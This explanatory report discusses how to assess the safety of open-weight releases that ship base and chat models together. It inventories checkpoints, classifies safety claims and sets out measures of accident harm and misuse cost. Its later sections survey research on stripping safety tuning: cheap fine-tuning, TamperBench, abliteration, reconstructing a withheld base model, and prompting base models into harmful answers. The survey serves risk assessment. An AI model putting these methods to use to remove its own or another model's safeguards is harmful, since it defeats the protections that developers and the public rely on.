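# Judging the safety of an open release that includes base and chat models

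## What base models, chat models and open releases are

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and change, which is called an open-weight release. Such a release often contains more than one model. Along with the chat model, which follows instructions and usually refuses harmful requests, the developer may publish the base model it was made from, and sometimes other versions too. The release bundle is everything from one model family that a developer makes available, at once or over time.

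Suppose a developer releases a chat model together with its untuned base model, and reports that the chat model refused nearly all of a few hundred harmful requests. This result applies only to the chat model, which refuses because of training that the base model never went through. Anyone who downloads the release can run either model. The release might still be harmless if the base model can't do much damage or if equally good tools are already free, but the chat model's refusal rate is not evidence for either.

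### How a base model becomes a chat model

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, taken at some point in training, that someone can run or train further. Developers save many and often publish only a few. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of its training, and they released the checkpoints and data along with the finished models. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) did much the same for a model with 16 billion weights. They list six checkpoints, one for each major stage, and only the third has "Base" in its name.

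Training starts with pretraining, in which the model's only task is to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. The smaller Olmo 3 model, which has seven billion weights, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of text that included web pages and scientific papers. According to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

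The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens that the team had selected for mathematics, code, question answering and reasoning. These were less than 2% of the total, yet the model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. A final stage, partly on long documents, let the model handle longer inputs and produced Olmo 3 Base. Training the larger version, with 32 billion weights, to this point took about 47 of the team's 56 days of training.

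The other nine days went on post-training, which has three steps:

- **Instruction tuning**, or supervised fine-tuning, uses requests paired with good responses. The model still predicts the next token, but now in text where an answer follows every request.
- **Preference training** uses two responses to the same request, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own attempts. A program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

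Safety tuning is the training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Olmo 3 has no separate step for it. Safety prompts are instead a small share of the data in the first two post-training steps. For the seven-billion-parameter "Think" model, which reasons at length before it answers, they made up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million instruction-tuning examples and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference prompts.

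That small share seems to have a large effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested each stage of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from two public test sets. They took one response per request and had another language model judge whether it gave real help with the harm. The table gives the share of unsafe answers at each stage of the "Instruct" line, whose models answer directly without long reasoning.

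| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench (436 requests) | AILuminate (1,200 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| After preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all the improvement occurs during instruction tuning. The later steps seem to reverse some of it, though part of that may be noise. When Latif and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned checkpoint a second time, its SORRY-Bench rate was 3.9%, the same as the finished model's. The rise on AILuminate is harder to attribute to noise, since the second run there gave 5.4%.

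The judge marked 39% of the base model's answers unsafe, counting only those that gave substantive help. The other 61% can therefore include answers that wandered off the subject as well as refusals. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which applies a different rule, put the base model at 55.4%.

Given the prompt "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms", a chat model explains photosynthesis, but a base model may continue with "Include a labelled diagram (6 marks)" and then a question about respiration, because a sentence like the prompt might well appear on a worksheet in its training text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, makes this comparison using the two versions of a small model, Ministral 3 3B. The base version treated the instruction as text to complete, while the instruction-tuned version answered it.

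A base model is not necessarily less able than a chat model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B Base solved 42% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 78% when the researchers fixed the first two tokens of each response to an opening that tends to come before careful working in the training data. A sibling model trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base scored 75%. In the team's own training runs, reinforcement learning mostly made the model start that way more often, raising the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65, while the text after it changed little. The base model therefore already had much of the skill, but a plain test had missed it. The experiments cover mathematics and code and don't show whether the same holds in dangerous fields, but a poor score from a base model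 is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

### Why the line between base and chat has blurred

In the textbook definition, a base model has only been pretrained. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models for reasoning, gives this definition and treats midtraining as further pretraining on a smaller set of unlabelled text, typically from one domain.

Olmo 3 Base does not quite fit the usual description of a base model, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare it for later training. Some of this material came from Tülu 3, an older instruction-tuning collection. The team kept the requests and responses but removed the special markers that show where a speaker's turn begins and ends. A model trained with the markers printed them in its own answers, and its score on one mathematics test fell from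 49 to 0. The team included the instruction and reasoning material because a data mix with it beat a mix without it on every group of base-model tests. Tülu 3 is also the source of the safety prompts used in Olmo 3's post-training. Some refusals may therefore have entered the base model's data before safety tuning began, which could account for part of its restraint in the table above.

Arcee AI has dealt with the problem by publishing two base models. *Trinity Large*, its announcement of a model with 400 billion weights, offers a "Base" checkpoint from the end of the full pretraining recipe, at 17 trillion tokens, and a "TrueBase" checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens, trained without any instruction data. The company describes the second as what "many would consider a true base model."

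Developers can also begin safety training during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a pretraining dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which an assistant declines the request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers built safety reflections into pretraining and then attacked the base model before any fine-tuning. The attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time, or 1.01% with a variant of the method, compared with 9.89% for a model with ordinary pretraining.

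The distinction between base and chat models is still useful. A base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. It continues text and has had no separate safety tuning. But the label "base" indicates little more than the stage of training, so a reader has to check the developer's description of the training data to find out whether it included instructions or refusals.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

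People can use the same checkpoint through a hosted service or by downloading its weights, and the developer has far more control over the hosted version. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, which receive the user's request and send back the answer. The provider can filter both, keep records, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These measures are called service-level safeguards because they are part of the service, not the model's weights.

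Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. A developer can ship a filter with the model, but, as Casper and colleagues point out, the user can trivially switch it off. The first misuse risk listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, is that the developer cannot see abuse happening or trace it to a source.

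A provider can correct a fault for every user of its service at once. When users have downloaded the weights, however, the correction is a new file that each of them has to choose to install, and those who prefer the faulty version can keep it.

Hosted and open models differ most sharply in whether the developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page, which would have helped by making the model harder to get. But people who already had copies could have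 kept running and sharing them.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. This applies to each checkpoint separately, so the order of release matters. A developer that has published only the chat model can still add the base model later, but it cannot withdraw the base model once it has published it. Test results can change the decision to publish only if they come in before the upload.

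The loss of control is also why many people want open weights. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and researchers can examine a model's internals in ways that no hosted service allows. Tse and colleagues discuss these benefits at as much length as the risks. The case for testing a bundle thoroughly does not depend on believing that developers should keep weights closed.

### Accidental harm and deliberate misuse

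What should such tests look for? The word "safe" covers two different worries here.

Accidental harm happens when people use a model without meaning any harm. Someone in distress might ask a chat model for advice and get a dangerous answer, or a small firm might build a customer-service tool on a base model and find that it insults customers. A firm that starts from a chat model could also weaken the model's restraint by accident, because further training can do this even when the data is ordinary, as Tse and colleagues note. Testing for accidental harm means running a checkpoint as ordinary users will, with the sort of prompts they write, and counting how often it goes wrong. The rate matters because a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations will reach many people if the model is popular.

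Average behaviour is a poor guide to the risk of misuse, where someone deliberately seeks help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. That person can repeat and reword a request many times. They can also remove the safety tuning, which researchers have repeatedly shown to be possible, or avoid it by downloading the base model. A test for misuse therefore has to find the most that a capable and determined person could get out of any checkpoint in the release. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through further training. Not every misuser needs such resources, because a skilled team can alter a model once and publish the result for anyone to run.

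The unsafe-answer rates that Latif and colleagues measured fall somewhere between those that ordinary users and determined misusers would get. Their requests were harmful, unlike most users' requests, but they made each one only once, and a determined misuser would be unlikely to stop after one attempt.

The two kinds of test can also rank a base model and a chat model differently. A base model's rambling and occasional abuse may do ordinary users little harm because few people will use it as a chatbot, while a chat model with a small failure rate and millions of users does more harm. The base model may well pose the greater risk of misuse, because it has most of the chat model's knowledge and has had no separate training to withhold it.

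## List every checkpoint and what is claimed about it

A reviewer starts by listing every checkpoint that people can download, along with the safety claims the developer has made about each one specifically. A checkpoint with no such claims still needs safety evidence.

Meta's Llama 2, from July 2023, is an early example of a paired release. Meta published a base model and a chat model at each of three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights), so the inventory has six entries. *Llama 2* (2023) reports how human raters judged the chat models' answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts. The base models were not part of that test, but both kinds were given an automated test for toxic text. About a quarter of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with almost none of the matching chat model's, and the paper warns developers not to deploy a base model without substantial safety tuning.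 Meta also trained a version with 34 billion weights but held it back because the team had not had time to attack it thoroughly to find faults.

Matching claims to checkpoints is fairly easy for Llama 2. It has become harder since, partly because families have grown.

### What belongs on the list

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models in five sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion weights. Each size comes as a base model and an instruction-tuned model, which makes ten entries, and the release includes other checkpoints as well.

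The Gemma 4 release also includes compressed copies. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which cuts the memory the largest model needs from 64 gigabytes to about 19, roughly what one high-end gaming card can hold. Google DeepMind trained these copies to work at low precision, so they are not just rounded versions of the originals. The company reports "minimal impact on quality", but quality scores don't measure whether a compressed model refuses as reliably as the original. A compressed copy therefore needs its own entry, especially as it may be the one most people can afford to run.

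Each Gemma 4 model also has a drafter, a small helper network that predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model works faster. A drafter takes its input from inside the main model and can't produce useful text alone, so a note beside the main model's entry in the list is enough.

Some model families offer reasoning as a separate checkpoint, and others offer it as a setting. Arcee AI publishes its reasoning model, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, as a separate download, while Gemma 4 has a "thinking mode" that the user switches on or off in the same weights. The inventory should record such modes, because a test with thinking off does not cover the model with thinking on.

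Intermediate checkpoints can make the list very long. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) mentions Pythia, a set of 16 research models with 154 public checkpoints each, or 2,464 in all. Olmicro, a recent successor from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, according to *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026). Ai2's *Olmicro* collection also offers "every intermediate checkpoint".

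Testing thousands of checkpoints one by one is impractical, so a sensible reviewer would group them into one entry per training run and pick out the last checkpoint and those just before and after a change in the training data. Ability can jump at such a change, as Olmo 3's mathematics score did during midtraining.

Basdevant and colleagues name two further kinds of weights that are easy to overlook. An adapter is a small set of changes that a user loads on top of an existing model, so the entry to list is the model with the adapter attached. A reward model scores other models' answers during training. It poses little direct danger, but people can use it to train other models.

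Finally, developers can add checkpoints to a family after its first release. Arcee AI's pages for *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and *Trinity-Large-Base* list three checkpoints in the family, while the page for the later *Trinity-Large-Thinking* lists four. On the page for the chat model, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, Arcee AI gives the number as three but lists four, presumably because someone added a line without updating the count. A reviewer who relied on the TrueBase page would miss the reasoning model, which may well be the most capable of the four. Every inventory therefore needs a date, and someone has to repeat it when the developer adds a checkpoint.

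For each entry, the reviewer should write down:

- its exact name, version and release date
- the checkpoint it was made from and the training that came in between
- its formats and modes, such as compressed copies or a thinking switch
- its licence
- each safety claim, with the test behind it and the checkpoint that took the test

The last item usually takes the longest, and often the honest entry is "not stated".

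### Where to look

There is rarely one page that lists every checkpoint. A reviewer can start with the project's front page, but it can leave out whole categories. For example, Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, keeps a news list for its recent open models. The list records twelve models between February and August 2026. None of them is a base model, although at least one, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, is available for download. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the list whether the newer Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 have public base models, and has to search the developer's account on Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, and on any other site the developer uses.

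Each model there has a page called a model card, which describes the model and how to use it. The card may not be specific to the checkpoint. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* is the card for a base model, but nearly all its text concerns the whole family. The benchmark scores are for the instruction-tuned models, according to a note above the table. The sample code under "Getting Started" also loads the instruction-tuned model, so someone who copies it from the base model's page will run that model instead of the base one. The page showed about 803,000 downloads of the base model in the previous month.

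Technical reports are better for explaining how a checkpoint was made, and some developers also publish the training record. In December 2026 OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released Prelude 9B, a base model with nine billion weights. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release includes earlier checkpoints, code, training logs and the data for the main phase of training. The data for the final phase is still to come. A reviewer would most want to see that data, because developers often add instructions to a base model's data late in training, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.

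Each checkpoint's licence also needs checking, because models in the same family can have different terms. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* reports that Alibaba put a permissive licence on the Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights and a restrictive one on the version with 2.4 trillion. Businesses above a $50 million threshold have to negotiate terms for the larger model or pay to use Alibaba's hosted service.

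The downloadable model is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and the hosted one is Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen describes the hosted model as based on the downloadable one "with more features", including image input and built-in tools. The hosted model should have its own line in the inventory so that nobody attributes its test results to the downloadable model.

The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation published in 2024, already provides a standard format for part of this work. Under the framework, developers should include a file named MOF.JSON that lists the components of a release and the licence for each. Basdevant and colleagues describe it as a "master inventory file". The file covers openness, not safety, so a reviewer would still have to add the claims about each checkpoint. But reviewers would have much less searching to do if more developers supplied one.

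### Which developers publish the base model

The table compares eight model families. Most include a base model.

| Family | Public base model? | Other public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google DeepMind) | Yes, in five sizes | Instruction-tuned models with a thinking mode, compressed copies, drafters |
| Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 (Qwen) | Yes for Qwen3.5; the news list names none for any version | Chat and reasoning models with 0.8 billion to 2.4 trillion weights |
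| Ministral 3 (Mistral AI) | Yes | Instruction-tuned models |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Yes | "Instruct" and "Think" models, checkpoints from every stage |
| Olmicro (Ai2) | Yes, in five sizes | Every intermediate checkpoint |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | Yes | Earlier checkpoints |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | Yes, two versions | A chat model and a reasoning model |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No | Reasoning models in two sizes, and two later models for classifying content |

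Developers differ in how plainly they describe what the base model lacks. On the TrueBase card, Arcee AI lists "Not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone" as the first known limitation and adds that the model may behave in "raw or unstable" ways. Google DeepMind gives no comparable warning on the card for the Gemma 4 base model. It encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their product, which is good advice for both base and chat models, but it doesn't tell them that the base model has had no separate safety tuning.

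### Reasons to publish a base model, or not to

Developers most often cite research as their reason for releasing a base model. Arcee AI presents TrueBase as a chance to study what a large model learns "from pretraining data alone", which is difficult once instruction data and later training have changed it. The VentureBeat reporter who covered TrueBase makes the same case, describing most open releases as "warped" by tuning that can hide what the model knows. Base models are useful for safety research too. Latif and colleagues needed the checkpoint Ai2 had published from before instruction tuning to show that Olmo 3's refusals came mostly from that tuning.

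A base model is also a convenient starting point for customisation. A company that wants a model for legal documents, for example, may not want a chat model's habits, which it would have to train away. If it starts from the base model instead, its own safety work is essential, because the base model has none of the chat model's safety work.

A third reason is that a chat model reflects its developer's value judgments about what is offensive, what counts as balanced and when to refuse. Someone who disagrees with those judgments can make different ones if the pretrained weights are open. Basdevant and colleagues note that open pretrained weights let people train models that fit the languages and cultures of different parts of the world.

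The main reason to withhold a base model is misuse, because publishing one saves a misuser the trouble of removing the chat model's refusals. How much trouble it saves depends on how hard the refusals are to remove and whether the base model is good enough at the task without further training. Arcee AI says one of TrueBase's limitations is that it takes "substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune", but this is only a weak safeguard against misuse.

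Developers can publish a base model with some safety training built in, rather than publishing an untuned one or none. Participants disagreed about this option at the Columbia Convening in February 2024, where Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people who work on openness in AI. Basdevant and colleagues recorded the arguments in an appendix to the proceedings. Supporters said that training on human preferences can reduce toxic and biased output, and some thought it did so without making the model less useful. Opponents argued that there is no "one true correct alignment" and that the world needs a variety of models to represent its cultures. Some developers had also found that such training makes a model's output less diverse. Safety researchers had shown that anyone with the weights could undo it cheaply, which led some to call it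 worthless in an open model. A third group held that the answer depends on the harm, since alignment protects against accidents but not against people who intend harm.

The third position seems the strongest, and it fits the difference between ordinary users and determined misusers. But the argument from cultural variety is weaker for the gravest harms. Cultures differ over what counts as an insult or a fair account of a war, and a base model that imposes one answer takes something away from its users. They disagree much less about helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer could leave contested matters alone and still build protection against weapons into the base model. The objection that people can undo the training applies in both cases, and *Beyond Safe Data* doesn't answer it, since its attacks came before any fine-tuning.

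### A withheld base model can be approximated

OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models in August 2025 without a base model. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released gpt-oss-20b-base, which he made by training the smaller OpenAI model further until it went back to continuing text. VentureBeat (2025) reported that this model would write things OpenAI's version refuses to write, including plans for illegal activities. In a short test, it also reproduced passages from three of six books word for word.

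Morris claimed to have recovered the "distribution with some error" of OpenAI's base model, not its weights. His model should give roughly the same probabilities for the next token as the unpublished one, although its weights may be different. Outsiders can't check how close it came, because they don't have the original to compare it with. Some of the chat training had clearly survived, because the model sometimes still answered like a polite assistant when Morris laid out a prompt as a conversation.

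This is one experiment on the smaller model, with only brief tests of the result, but it shows that people can get something like a base model even when the original is withheld. The approximation may be good enough for a misuser, who mainly wants a capable model that doesn't refuse. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what pretraining alone taught the model, because OpenAI's later training still affects it. Withholding the base model may therefore hinder researchers more than misusers.

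Morris's model is not part of OpenAI's release, and OpenAI is not responsible for describing it. A reviewer of gpt-oss should still note that it exists, because the inventory entry "No public base model", though accurate for the release, would mislead readers about what people can run.

### Four kinds of claim

With the checkpoints listed, the reviewer can turn to the claims. Safety claims about models come in four kinds, and each needs different evidence.

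A **behaviour** claim describes what a model does when people use it, for example that it refuses harmful requests. Google DeepMind makes one when it reports that the Gemma 4 models "produced minimal policy violations" across all sizes, with safety filters off. It gives no rate and doesn't specify whether the base models were tested, though the same wording appears on the base model's card. The company's policies concern the answers an assistant should and shouldn't give, and it reports aligning "our fine-tuned models" with them, so the result probably applies to the instruction-tuned models. The base model's entry in the inventory should read "not stated".

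A **capability** claim is about what a model can do or, in a safety argument, what it can't do even for someone who tries hard. Refusals are not evidence that a model lacks a capability, because it may refuse to explain something it is able to explain. A low score on a casual test isn't evidence either, as Olmo 3's base model showed. The strength of a capability claim depends on how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out.

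A **comparison** claim is that a release adds little to what people can already get. OpenAI made one for gpt-oss when it concluded that the models did not substantially advance the biological capabilities of open models. Such a claim needs a named set of alternatives and a date. It is easily confused with a comparison of how two generations of models behave, such as Google DeepMind's report that Gemma 4 greatly improved on Gemma 3 in content safety. That improvement doesn't show whether Gemma 4 makes a misuser more capable, because a more able model could well do so even if it behaves better.

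A **process** claim describes what the developer did, such as filtering the training data, hiring outside testers or following a written policy. Google DeepMind states on the Gemma 4 card that the family undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". This may be true, but it doesn't show how the models performed. The same evaluations also don't mean the same protection, since Google can monitor a hosted Gemini model but not a downloaded Gemma.

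Process claims are the easiest to make about a whole family, because one team usually prepares all the checkpoints under one policy. But "we tested the models" is true of a particular checkpoint only if that checkpoint was tested, so a reviewer can ask for the name of each file that was tested.

Developers often use one kind of claim to support another. This is fine if the first claim does support the second, and a later addition to the gpt-oss family shows how to check whether it does.

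### Reusing a result for a new checkpoint

In October 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which it made by training the gpt-oss models to label content according to a written policy, such as a website's rules for posts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers their safety.

For its new models, OpenAI did not repeat its earlier study of the worst that people could do with gpt-oss. It said it had trained them "without any additional biological or cybersecurity data" and had therefore determined that the earlier work "cross applies". OpenAI uses the process claim about training data to extend a capability claim from one checkpoint to another.

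OpenAI doesn't recommend the new models for chat, but it tested their behaviour as chat models because anyone could use them that way. An automated grader judged their answers in conversations that OpenAI designed to resemble real and difficult use. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in five of the eleven categories.

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
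|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 5.0% | 13.6% | 10.7% | 16.5% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 9.0% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 18.3% | 20.8% | 25.6% | 34.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.3% | 5.5% | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Personal data | 11.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 9.4% |

Each new model did worse than its original in nine of the eleven categories, and the larger model's unsafe answers about self-harm intent nearly tripled. OpenAI's description of the models as generally on par with the originals, with "some minor degradations in certain categories", is therefore generous. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of conversations in each category. On an older and easier set of requests, the new models' scores stayed within about three points of the originals' in nearly every category.

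Training unrelated to chat still changed how the models behaved in chat. If OpenAI had reused the old refusal rates, as it reused the worst-case study, the rates would have been wrong. Claims about behaviour should therefore be limited to the checkpoint that was tested.

The case for reusing OpenAI's earlier capability result is fairly good. That study measured a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had specially trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone who wanted a dangerous version of gpt-oss-safeguard could start from gpt-oss instead, which was already public, so the new models raise the worst case only if their extra training gives someone misusing them a head start. A model that learns to flag dangerous content might well learn from examples of it, but OpenAI's statement about the data rules that out for the two fields that matter most here. General ability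 also seems not to have grown much. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, with the models reasoning at full effort, the larger one went from 81.3 to 80.9 and the smaller from 75.7 to 76.8.

OpenAI reported no biology or cybersecurity capability tests on the new models, so a direct check is missing. A few of the cheaper tests would have shown whether the two versions still scored alike, and an unexpected result could have prompted the full study.

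The same reasoning helps with other families. A worst-case result can reasonably pass from an original to a model made from it if three conditions hold:

- The earlier test included further training by a skilled team, so that it measured more than the original's everyday performance.
- The new training added no knowledge or skill in the dangerous field.
- The new model has no important new abilities, such as image input, a much longer memory for text or better use of tools.

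A capability result for Trinity Large's earlier, "lightly post-trained" chat model would be a poor basis for a claim about *Trinity-Large-Thinking*. Arcee AI describes the later model as reasoning-optimised and trained to act as an agent, and those general skills could help with a cyberattack even if no cybersecurity data went into the training.

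## Work out what a claim about the chat model leaves open

A chat model's refusal rate is a claim about how one checkpoint behaves. If the inventory lists other checkpoints, a reviewer needs to work out how much of the release's risk the rate covers before choosing what else to test.

### What a refusal rate establishes

A refusal rate measures how often the chat model, as the developer shipped it, refuses requests like the ones in the test. This is useful evidence of how the model will respond to ordinary users, because most of them run it unchanged and take the first answer they get. A school that installs the unmodified model, for example, can expect it to refuse most plainly harmful requests from pupils.

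Even then, the rate can depend heavily on how people word their requests. In a 2026 pilot study, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the results in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% of requests that had the same technical content and stated a research purpose. In 15% of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. A test that only looks for refusal phrases could count those responses as safe.

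The chat model's refusal rate doesn't show what information the model contains, how it would behave after someone retrained it, or how the base model would respond to the same requests. These are the questions that matter when judging what a determined downloader could do with the release.

### One measure for accidents, another for misuse

For ordinary use, a sensible measure is the average harm across all the checkpoints, weighted by how much people use each one:

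H(release) = sum over checkpoints v of share(v) × harm(v)

Here share(v) is the fraction of all conversations that use checkpoint v, and harm(v) is the fraction of checkpoint v's conversations that go wrong. In an invented example, the chat model handles 95% of conversations and 0.1% of those go wrong, while the base model handles the other 5% and 2% of those go wrong. H is then 0.095% plus 0.1%, or about one conversation in 500. The base model accounts for slightly more than half of the harm, despite its small share of conversations.

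Developers of open models rarely know the real shares. Download counts are a rough guide, because one download might serve one hobbyist or a product with a million users. A fuller version of H would also give a dangerous medical answer more weight than an insult. But even a rough estimate can show whether the chat model's refusal rate covers most of the ordinary risk.

An average is the wrong measure for misuse, because a misuser can choose the most convenient checkpoint and ignore the others. The protection that a release offers is therefore the cost of the cheapest route to a dangerous ability:

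C(release) = minimum over checkpoints v of cost(v)

Cost(v) covers everything a person would need to get the ability from checkpoint v, including computing, data, time and skill. Dollars are a convenient unit for all of this, though skill doesn't convert neatly. If no amount of work would produce the ability from a checkpoint, its cost is infinite and doesn't affect the minimum. If using two checkpoints together costs less than using either one alone, the combination counts as another route.

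Adding a checkpoint can lower C but never raise it. The old routes remain, so the new checkpoint either adds an easier one or leaves C unchanged. A developer can lower H by publishing a better chat model that draws users away from a worse one, but this doesn't raise C, because a misuser can keep using the old model.

C has a separate value for each dangerous ability, since a model that readily writes scam emails may be useless for making a weapon. Estimating C requires demanding tests, such as malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. C matters less if another model already offers the same ability at lower cost, because the release then adds less marginal risk.

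### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a chat model with ordinary safety tuning, and undoing its refusals would cost $200. Making the base model follow instructions well enough to be useful would cost $500. Publishing the base model as well then adds nothing to the risk of misuse, because anyone who wants the ability can get it from the chat model for $200.

Suppose the developer gives the chat model a durable safeguard (a protection in the weights that remains costly to remove after download), which raises the cost of the chat route to $50,000. C is then $50,000 if the developer publishes only the chat model, but $500 if it also publishes the base model, so the safeguard loses 99% of its value.

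| Protection on the chat model | C if only the chat model is public | C if the base model is public too |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | $200 | $200 |
| Durable safeguard | $50,000 | $500 |

The chat model and its refusal rate could be the same in both columns. Even a very thorough test of the chat model alone, including attempts to remove the safeguard, would put the protection at $50,000 when the real figure was $500.

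The example also shows that the harm done by publishing a base model depends on how well the developer has protected the chat model. Publishing the base loses little if the chat model's safeguards are weak, but it removes nearly all the benefit of a durable safeguard that the developer has invested heavily in.

### The argument that the base model adds nothing

At the Columbia Convening, some participants called safety training worthless in an open model because people could undo it so cheaply. A developer might go a step further and argue that, since refusals are cheap to remove, publishing the base model as well changes nothing. The top row of the table is a case where this is true. For the argument to hold in general, four things have to be true:

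1. Removing the chat model's refusals is cheap.
2. The altered chat model is at least as useful to a misuser as the base model.
3. People who would misuse the base model are able and willing to use an altered chat model instead.
4. Refusals will stay cheap to remove.

### How cheap it is to remove refusals

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports largely removing the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and a budget of under $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered version refused five. The altered version kept its general ability, scoring 63% on a broad knowledge test compared with 62% before.

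In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) weakened the safety of a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made the model respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safety, but less.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have not proved much harder to alter. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the answers complied. It counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that agrees to everything but has become incompetent is little help to anyone.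 Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74.

Five of the 21 models were versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The most successful defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general test before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. In smaller trials, Hossain and colleagues found models with 32 and 70 billion weights about as easy to alter as models with eight billion.

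Refusals can be removed from the largest open models too. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert tester cut its refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares five open releases with their predecessors and concludes that removing refusals did not become uniformly harder in the later ones.

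The claim that refusals are cheap to remove is therefore well supported for ordinary safety tuning. But these figures cover only what skilled people spent, not what it takes to acquire that skill, which for some misusers would be the largest part of cost(v).

### Whether the base model is more useful

A base model's difficulty following instructions does not necessarily make it safe from misuse. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used prompting alone to get five base models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to answer harmful requests. They used 240 requests in eight categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm, and compared the answers with those of the matching chat models after malicious training. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how well it obeyed the malicious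 request.

| Model | Average of five marks: base | Average of five marks: altered chat | Obedience: base | Obedience: altered chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.30 | 3.93 | 4.44 | 3.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.15 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 3.28 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.20 | 3.70 | 4.22 | 3.14 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 3.80 | 3.54 | 4.41 | 4.34 |
| InternLM 7B | 3.99 | 2.96 | 4.30 | 3.74 |

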